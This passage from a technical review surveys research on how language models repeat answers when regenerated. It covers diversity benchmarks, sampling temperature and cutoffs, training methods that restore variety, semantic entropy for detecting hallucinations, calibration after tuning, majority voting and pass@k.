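A chatbot can tell the same joke in different words, so in *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer.

Their test has 1,100 prompts. They wrote 100 themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each of 20 models answered every prompt ten times at temperature 1, without access to its earlier answers. The researchers then labelled 1,000 pairs by hand and trained a small model on them to sort the answers into groups. Its labels matched human labels on 79 of 100 other pairs, so the counts are approximate.

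The second score in the table below also accounts for quality. It assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another, and it gives no credit for repeats. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.2 out of 10.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Combined score out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
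| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Small models gave the most varied answers. Some of that variety wasn't useful, since Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers but had a low combined score. But Gemma 2 2B had the highest combined score of all 20 models, ahead of versions several times its size. All of these models are now old, but the Valparaíso result suggests that newer ones still often repeat answers.

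Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. When asked to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, they suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Five answers from GPT-4o were Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o chose the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times, while the eight people chose eight different cars.

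This compares one model with a group of people, each of whom would probably name the same car every time. *NoveltyBench* acknowledges this and does not settle how much variety users want. A user who asks for a horse's name probably wants ideas they haven't seen yet, but may prefer the same answer each time when asking which car to buy.

### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether users can get different answers by switching chatbots when one keeps repeating itself. They ran more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, and report on 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The researchers measured how similar the answers were in meaning, scoring similarity as one minus the semantic distance used for Olmo 3.

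In 79% of cases, a single model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so switching models often added only a little variety. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, from companies in different countries, scored 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

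*Ask Again* found that switching products changed the recommendations much more than asking again did. This seems to be the opposite result, but the two studies measured different things. *Ask Again* compared the items on each list, whereas a measure of overall meaning may rate two lists of board games as close even if they share few games.

Jiang and colleagues could not tell why models from different companies are so alike. They suggest that the models may share training data or may have been trained on text that other models wrote. Olmo 3 Think, for example, learned to answer by imitating text from two other models.

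### How similar is too similar?

Any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, which accounts for part of a similarity of 0.8. To measure how much, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas.

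Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the tests in *Artificial Hivemind*. So the answers repeat ideas more than the shared request can explain, but only by a factor of two or three. The gap looks far larger against answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes these scores as only a guide to the scale.

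The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional chart, 1,250 answers from 25 models formed two groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Rarer comparisons included a glacier and a candle. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares total more than 100%.

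Time was also the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, based on their measures of how similar a single model's answers are to each other. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reflecting human habits. The researchers tried to collect metaphors from people online for comparison, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

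A second statistic in *Artificial Hivemind* is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. That number would be one if each model had its own distinctive answers, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. An average of eight means there is some overlap between models, but nobody has calculated what the number would be for models that are truly varied.

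### Why a higher temperature doesn't repair this

A higher temperature helps bad tokens as well as good ones, and the two are mixed together in the model's ranking.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested which tokens were good by forcing a model to use each candidate in turn, letting it finish the text by always taking the top token, and having a second model score the result out of 10. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B was writing a short story that began with "In". Its top-ranked next token, "2045", led to a good story about the last library. The 201st, "Obsidian", led to an equally good one about a city where the baker sells loaves of silence. The 208th, "eeded", produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." Yet the story from "Darth", ranked 35,007th, was about a droid in Darth Vader's castle and scored 10.

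No setting that relies on rank can keep "Obsidian" and "Darth" while excluding "eeded". Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better. When the researchers required 80% of the surviving tokens to be good, the cutoff still removed most of the good continuations, and the share it kept did not rise steadily with model size.

Models give too much probability to their first few choices, so even a perfect ranking would not be enough. Suppose a model has to write a random digit, the ten digits hold the top ten places in its ranking, and each token is 0.63 times as likely as the one above it. The model then writes a digit 99% of the time, but the top-ranked digit makes up 37% of those cases and the last only 0.6%. Measured by entropy, the variety equals that of 5.6 equally likely digits. Raising the temperature a little more than fourfold changes the ratio from 0.63 to 0.9. This increases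 the variety to the equivalent of 9.6 digits, but 35% of the draws are then not digits.

Longer answers make the choice worse, because the losses multiply. The table extends the example to four digits in a row. Variety is the effective number of valid answers divided by the 10,000 possible answers.

| | One digit: valid | One digit: variety | Four digits: all valid | Four digits: variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
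| Lower temperature | 99% | 56% | 96% | 10% |
| Higher temperature | 65% | 96% | 18% | 84% |

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result for probabilities that fall by a fixed ratio from one token to the next. When almost every answer has to be valid, each position that offers more than one good token cuts the remaining variety at least roughly in half. After ten such positions, less than about a thousandth of the possible variety is left. Real probabilities tend instead to drop steeply at first and then level off into a long tail, so a higher temperature can let in even more bad tokens.

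A second theorem covers cutoffs such as top-k and top-p when good and bad tokens are mixed. A single bad token ruins an answer, so a reply that must be valid 90% of the time can include only about two steps at which 5% of the tokens that survive the cutoff are bad. The cutoff has to be stricter at every other step, which discards some good continuations along with the bad ones. The share of good answers the model can reach therefore shrinks exponentially with length, whichever rule sets the cutoff.

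Tests on 14 models, with tasks such as writing random numbers and naming a random US state, showed the same conflict between validity and variety. The conflict doesn't always come from the ranking of tokens. In the state test on Llama 3.1 8B, a cutoff set using the true number of valid tokens at each step could produce every state with equal probability and no invalid answers. Ordinary cutoffs did worse because they rely on a guess at that number. When the task was to write random numbers with a condition on their sum, even the cutoff based on the true number fell short, so the ranking was also part of the problem.

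The researchers also tried removing the bad tokens, using the labels from their scoring test, but only for the first two tokens of each answer. They compared this with two ordinary settings, top-k and temperature alone, each tuned to give the most variety while keeping at least 80% of answers valid. The average semantic distance between answers was 0.40 with the bad tokens removed, 0.33 with top-k and 0.25 with temperature alone. The scores varied a lot between tests, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the model clearly already contained good alternatives. Finding them required completing and scoring a separate text for each candidate token, which is far too slow for a chatbot.

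Jiang and colleagues had less success with a newer cutoff called min-p, which keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With that fraction set to a tenth, 81% of pairs of responses had a similarity above 0.7, even at temperature 2. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that this result is much evidence about other remedies, because they reanalyzed human ratings and found no sign that min-p increases variety.

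### Asking for several answers at once

A user who wants variety can ask for it in the message. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute much of the sameness to raters' preference for familiar text, propose a method they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. If the model gives the first joke a probability of 0.35, a program would show that joke 35% of the time.

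The reasoning behind this method is that tuning makes the most typical response more likely, but what counts as typical depends on the request. The typical response to a request for one joke is a well-known joke, while a request for five typically gets a list of five different ones. The model writes the probabilities in the list as text, and they needn't match how often it would tell each joke if asked for only one. The method is useful only if they differ.

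In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as with an ordinary request, and no loss of factual accuracy in their other tests. But the probabilities may not be the cause of the gain. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (April 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that just asks for as many valid answers as possible, and verbalized sampling did about as well or worse. They also found that a single request for all the answers produced a more diverse set than asking for one or two at a time.

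### Why a list differs from regenerating

Asking for a list gets different cities because the model reads the earlier items before it writes the next one. Lists seldom repeat an item, so the model gives a low probability to any city it has already named, and the other cities become more likely. A regenerated answer normally starts without the earlier answers, so the most likely city is as likely as before.

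In the kitten-name example, after tuning with $\beta$ at 0.01, a user would have to regenerate about 37,000 times on average to see Misty once. If the model instead writes a list and never repeats a name, Misty is almost certain to come second. The third name would be Gravel, which the raters liked least. A long enough list will always reach the weaker answers, and the user has to filter them out.

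The effect also occurs when a user asks for answers one at a time. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues distinguish enumeration, where the model writes all the answers in one pass, from iterative sampling, where it writes them one after another with the earlier ones in its context. Typing "give me a different answer" into a chat is an everyday version of iterative sampling.

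*NoveltyBench* tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro. When each model could see all its previous answers and had to give a different one, its eight answers were about as varied as those of the eight people. Rewording the question each time or telling the model beforehand that it was a producer of unique answers helped only a little.

Schaeffer and colleagues got a more mixed result from rewording their request for a metaphor. They tried five new versions, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more varied in meaning, and under the strongest versions the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Asking for originality can make a model use its most common idea less often without producing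 many new ones, whereas a list of earlier answers rules out specific repeats.

Asking for a list doesn't restore all the variety that training removed. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* compared tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with their base versions on stories that began "Once upon a time". Asking for several stories in one conversation made the tuned models' stories more varied, but still less varied than the base models'.

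Asking for a list can also lower the quality of the answers. Liu and colleagues had 18 open models list 50 answers to each request. The model that did best overall on real users' requests gave about 43 different answers out of 50, but their average quality was about 3 out of 10. The model that gave the best set varied by request. Always picking the best model in advance would raise the combined score for quality and variety from 23.8% to 33.0% of the maximum. A program trained to make that choice reached 26.3%.

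### Rewarding good but unlikely answers

Prompts leave the model's probabilities for an ordinary request as they were. To change those, developers have to change the training. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which follows from their formula for the ratio between two answers. At the optimum, two answers are equally likely when

$$R(A) - R(B) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}$$

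The answer that was rarer before training needs a higher reward to become as likely as the other, and the formula gives the exact difference. During training, MARA identifies the answers that are good enough and picks as the anchor one that already has a high probability under the reference model. It then raises the rewards of the other good answers until the equation holds.

In the kitten example, suppose Smokey and Misty both count as good and $\beta$ is 0.1. Smokey is the anchor, with a reward of 1.1 and a reference probability of 0.5. Misty's reference probability is 0.3, so its reward rises from 1.0 to 1.1 + 0.1 × log(0.5/0.3), or about 1.151. At the new optimum, Smokey and Misty each have a probability of just under 50%, compared with 82% and 18% before. Gravel doesn't count as good, so its reward isn't raised and its probability stays below 0.1%.

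GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using tasks with and without checkable answers, and on a model that designs molecules. They report more variety with no loss of quality. But a small loss is possible, as in the kitten-name example, where the average reward by the original scores falls from 1.08 to 1.05 because MARA treats a slightly worse answer as equal to the best one. Users get a worse name more often if Smokey really was better, but they lose nothing if its 0.1 advantage only reflected raters' liking for familiar names. The developer decides how much loss to accept by choosing the score an answer needs to count as good. MARA also can't raise the reward of an answer that never comes up in training, so it may do little for very rare ones.

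### Choosing the subject before writing

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, from May 2026, focuses on imitation training instead. It treats a response as two decisions, what to write about and how to write it. Imitation training is meant to teach a model how to respond well, but it also teaches the model to choose the same few subjects that appear in its training examples.

The remedy is to have the model write out its first decision, about what the response will contain. In pretraining, each document begins with short notes on its contents. For a passage from a novel, the notes might list the topic (family relationships), the action (a departure) and the characters' names. The examples in imitation training also have notes, but training adjusts the model only on the response, so the model should still choose subjects as widely as it learned to in pretraining. Given a request,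 the model first writes notes and then a response to match. Regenerating draws new notes, so the second story is more likely to have a different setting or plot.

Some models trained this way lost only a sixth as much diversity as models with ordinary imitation training. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary tuning and the base model. More examples made ordinary models less varied but made the models with notes more varied.

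According to the paper, the responses are as good as those from ordinary training, and more varied at a given level of quality. The main drawback is that the notes have to be there from pretraining onwards, so a company can't simply add the method to a chatbot it has already built.

### Giving each attempt a different role

*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) describes a method that works on a finished chat model. In training, the model answers each request six times, each time with a different instruction at the start: "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on, with no description of the roles. Each answer earns a reward for quality, plus a reward for its distance from the nearest of the other five. An answer can earn the second reward only if it is good enough compared with what the original model would have written, and the method penalizes tricks such as switching language or rambling.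 Over time, the model learns to give different answers in different roles.

The title comes from a test in which the model had to name a shade of blue 100 times. Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before this training and 40 after it. The table shows results with written reasoning turned off and on. Distance is the average semantic distance between answers from different roles. The last two rows show results for single answers with no role.

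| | Reasoning off: before | Reasoning off: after | Reasoning on: before | Reasoning on: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance, open-ended requests | 0.132 | 0.482 | 0.136 | 0.909 |
| Distance, NoveltyBench | 0.224 | 0.470 | 0.258 | 0.800 |
| Quality, NoveltyBench | 4.58 | 5.47 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 84.5% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 83.9% |
| Average of seven ability tests | 62.9% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 76.8% |

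With reasoning off, the answers became more varied and better, perhaps because the training rewarded quality as well as distance. With reasoning on, variety rose much more, but quality on NoveltyBench fell by nearly a third and the model got more word problems wrong. A distance of 0.909 is close to what unrelated texts would score, so some of those answers may have had little to do with the request. Another model's quality score on NoveltyBench, that of GLM-4-9B, also fell, from 4.14 to 2.70, even though its reasoning was off.

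The quality check is essential. When the researchers rewarded only distance, the answers varied even more, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles.

A measure of distance can also reward variety that a reader would find odd. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of the best, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After training, the six roles chose six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. This suggests that the roles had partly learned to vary a title instead of choosing different kinds of book.

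Without a role, the model is meant to behave like an ordinary chatbot, so a company could use roles only when variety is welcome. For example, it could attach a new role number each time a user regenerates a story, and leave the number out when the user asks for Einstein's birthday.

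## Facts and mathematics: what disagreement between answers reveals

If a chatbot gives two different dates for Einstein's birthday, at least one of them is wrong. For questions with a single right answer, researchers can therefore look for errors by asking repeatedly and checking whether the answers differ. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is true, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

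### Grouping answers by meaning

Some of a model's false statements are arbitrary, so asking the same question again may produce a different answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call these confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

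To detect such cases, they have the model answer a question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simplest version, $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, and the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

If all ten answers mean the same thing, $H$ is 0. If nine share one meaning and the tenth differs, it is −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.33. A split of five, three and two gives 1.03, and ten different answers give 2.30. A program could flag a question that scores 1.03 and accept one that scores 0.33. The score doesn't show which group is right, and in the nine-to-one split the single differing answer could be the correct one.

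Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using ten answers per question. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without regard to meaning. The models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old.

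The grouping sometimes fails. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The software treated these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

Comparing longer texts takes an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different topics, such as family and work. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into individual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared new answers to those questions with the original claim.

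### The same mistake every time

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly it performs on these errors. They counted an error as consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as it.

The tests used trivia and science questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied between attempts with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for consistent errors was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse. Scores can fall below 0.5 because a mistake that never varies has an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers vary and so have higher entropy.

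In a comparison of models with up to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many that stayed the same. So as models grew, regenerating would fail to expose a larger share of their remaining mistakes.

Consistent errors are common even on ordinary test questions. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each four-option general knowledge question ten times. At temperature 1, Llama 3.3 70B chose the same option at least nine times out of ten on 94% of the questions. That option was wrong on 16% of all the questions, or about one in six of those it answered consistently.

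Agreement between answers can be a much less reliable sign of correctness on harder questions. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding analysed answers that 53 students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 attempts at each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

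The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, and some of the official answers may be wrong. Ding therefore repeated part of the test in May 2026 with fixed versions and 48 questions. The larger model's answers again agreed with each other more often, but each model's majority answer was right on 48% of the questions. In a small check on newer models, among questions where at least 80% of a model's answers agreed, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 20%.

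Agreement between answers was still positively related to correctness in all 12 of Ding's main comparisons, though never strongly. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports accuracy of 42% to 83% when agreement was high, depending on the test. Seeing the same answer several times should therefore make a user more confident in it, but how much more depends on the model and the difficulty of the question.

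Changing a question slightly can reveal more than repeating it. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content across all the orders on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Part of the models' apparent confidence in an answer came from its position in the list.

Asking a different model can also catch many errors, though two models that agree may share a misconception. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a mistake, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. Ding found 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on ten of these, compared with about five expected by chance. These results can't be compared directly, because Tan's figure includes questions the second model got right, while Ding's covers only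 questions both models missed.

### Calibration before and after tuning

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Researchers can measure confidence by the probability a model assigns to an answer, or by how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

Researchers calculate the expected calibration error by sorting a model's answers into bands by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps, with more weight given to bands with more answers. Suppose half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time, while the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.1.

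In a well-known early comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in six newer open models. The table compares each base model with its tuned version on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question.

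| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

The tuned models got more questions right, but their probabilities became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

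Those figures come from the probabilities of single tokens. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured something closer to what a user sees when regenerating a response. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the size of the largest group with how often its answer was right. Base models that answered without reasoning first were nearly always well calibrated, even some with fewer than a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the one trained by imitation were better calibrated than the one that was also trained with DPO.

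Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to what each kind of training rewards. Suppose that on some set of questions, a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to the other answers would make the model better at predicting text, so pretraining tends to correct the mismatch. Imitation training uses the same measure of success, but nothing in training to maximise a reward corrects overconfidence, because it uses a different measure.

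Answers can agree more without becoming much more accurate. For example, suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with two plausible answers. On each question it gives one answer 60% of the time, and this more likely answer is right on 60 of the questions, so the model is well calibrated. Training then raises the more likely answer's probability to 95% on every question. Two attempts at a question now agree about 90% of the time, up from 52%. A single attempt is right 59% of the time, also up from 52%, but the more likely answer is still right on only 60 questions.

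Pinhanez and colleagues found a similar pattern. At temperature 1, the base version of Llama 3 8B answered only 11% of questions consistently, and 94% of those answers were right. The tuned version answered 50% consistently, and 86% of those were right. Lowering the tuned model's temperature to 0.3 raised the consistent share to 79%, but only 73% of those answers were right. Its overall accuracy rose only from 62% to 65%. The accuracy of consistent answers differs partly because, when a model's answers vary more, the few questions it answers consistently are probably the easiest.

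Developers can try to restore the link between agreement and truth through training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a second reward to the usual one for correct answers, intended to make right answers agree with one another and wrong ones differ.

Users can also ask the chatbot how sure it is, but the reply depends on whether the answer is presented as the model's own or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the models' confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. The models were better calibrated when the answer appeared as the user's.

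### When the reasoning changes too

On a second attempt, the model also generates new reasoning, which the product may hide or only summarize. One attempt might solve an equation by factoring and another with the quadratic formula, and both could get the right result. Different explanations therefore don't indicate a problem if both are sound and reach the same answer. But one attempt could also drop a minus sign and get a different result.

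Written reasoning can make a model's answers look less certain than they should. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school word problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts reached other answers. A user who saw two attempts disagree might have doubted an answer that would have been the most common across 50 attempts.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, examined models' wrong answers. The study compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else about each model. Each version answered every problem in five test sets eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. If a model gives four wrong answers, three of them "12" and one "15", then three of the six possible pairs match, so the chance is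 0.5.

Turning reasoning on raised this figure in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. It also rose when Althoubi compared only problems on which both versions had made at least two errors, so the increase isn't simply due to the reasoning version's errors being on harder problems. When a model makes a mistake with reasoning on, a second attempt is more likely to repeat it than with reasoning off. But reasoning also made mistakes less common, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts succeeded fell from 37% to 14%.

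### Voting and counting any success

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, runs a model several times and keeps the most common final answer. Pass@k measures something else, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer. With three attempts, the right answer wins the vote if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), a total probability of about 65%. The probability that at least one attempt is right, called pass@3, is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

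The last column of the table shows a different model, which always answers 60% of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others.

| Attempts | Majority vote right | At least one right | Either measure, for a model that never varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 94% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 99% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | over 99.9% | 60% |

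Both models are 60% accurate, but repeated attempts help only the first model. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each attempt at a question has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong answers all match, a majority vote among three attempts is right only 35% of the time.

Voting works much better when wrong answers differ from one another. If no two wrong answers are the same, two right answers out of five are enough to win, and when each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, at least two are right 91% of the time. Althoubi's result matters for voting because matching errors are harder to outvote. Yet on MATH-500, voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors a single attempt would make, both for reasoning models and for others. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't reliably improve on a simple vote in any of 280 comparisons.

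Agreement can also help decide when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulation, stopping once the answers reached a clear consensus took 60% fewer attempts for the same error rate.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run five programs against a set of tests and keep one that passes, but someone with five different answers to a history question may well have the right one without knowing which it is.

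### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Pass@k is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the training methods of the time mainly made a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

They compared base models with versions that had received this training. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on all the mathematics tests. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

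A hypothetical example shows how training can improve a model's first attempts but reduce the share of problems it solves over many attempts. Before training, the model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Afterwards, it has an 80% chance on 70% of the problems and no chance on the others. Its success rate on first attempts rises from 10% to 56%. But with 12 attempts per problem, the original model solves 72% of the problems and the trained one 70%. With 30 attempts, the original solves 96% and the trained one still solves 70%.

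Luck doesn't seem to explain how the base model reaches the right number when it has hundreds of attempts, though the checks on this were small. Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning on the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25. They found the same for five of the six hardest solvable problems from the 2024 AIME competition. Programs that pass a full set of tests are also very unlikely to be lucky guesses.

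A deeper disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use if nobody can pick it out, so making it common helps users. On long tasks, making a rare solution common is almost the same as adding a new ability. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it can do every step but completes the whole task only about once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for anyone to find by sampling. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time.

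The evidence also comes from particular training runs on open models available in 2025. Yue and colleagues present the narrowing as a weakness of those methods and suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome it. They found that training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve. Their results are good evidence about how those runs worked, but they don't show a limit on what reinforcement learning can teach.

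### Keeping more than one solution

A reward for correctness is the same for a repeated solution as for a new one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a test of problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour. Software checks each answer and identifies which solution it is, so a new wording doesn't count as a new solution. Their main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions.

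After reinforcement learning, this chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B. Olmo 3's correct answers to mathematics problems also became more similar. The number of programming problems, out of 128, that Qwen2.5-3B solved in more than one way fell from 73 before training to as few as 22 after one form of training.

Recent commercial models also give a narrow range of solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but it found an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. In programming, 512 attempts at a problem produced an average of between one and four different solutions, out of several hundred possible. Someone who regenerates a correct answer from such a model will usually get the same solution again.

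As a fix, d'Aliberti and colleagues propose saving one example of each correct solution the model finds during training and continuing to train on all of them equally, so that the model practices rare solutions as much as common ones. Compared with the same training without saved examples, this improved both accuracy and the variety of correct solutions in models of three sizes.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, change the reward instead. A correct answer earns a bonus that is larger if the answer was unlikely before training, and wrong answers get no such bonus. With a bonus of $-\gamma \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the formula for the optimal policy gives correct answers probabilities in proportion to

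$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1-\gamma/\beta}$$

If one correct solution started out 15 times as likely as another, setting $\gamma$ to half of $\beta$ reduces that ratio to the square root of 15, about 3.9, and setting $\gamma$ equal to $\beta$ makes the two solutions equally likely. In tests, a version of this training technique improved both first-attempt success and pass@k over ordinary reinforcement learning, by up to 6.7% on the 2024 AIME problems.

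A model that loses alternative ways of solving problems may eventually become less accurate. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) found that accuracy could rise for a while in training and then drop abruptly, which they attribute to the model settling on a single strategy. This happened with five training methods, including one with a KL penalty. In their remedy, another model suggests several ways to solve each problem, and the model in training has to try each one without letting any of them dominate. This raised scores on some tests by as much as 13.4 percentage points. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead spread probability across a group of answers according to their rewards, which improved mathematics scores by 2.0%.

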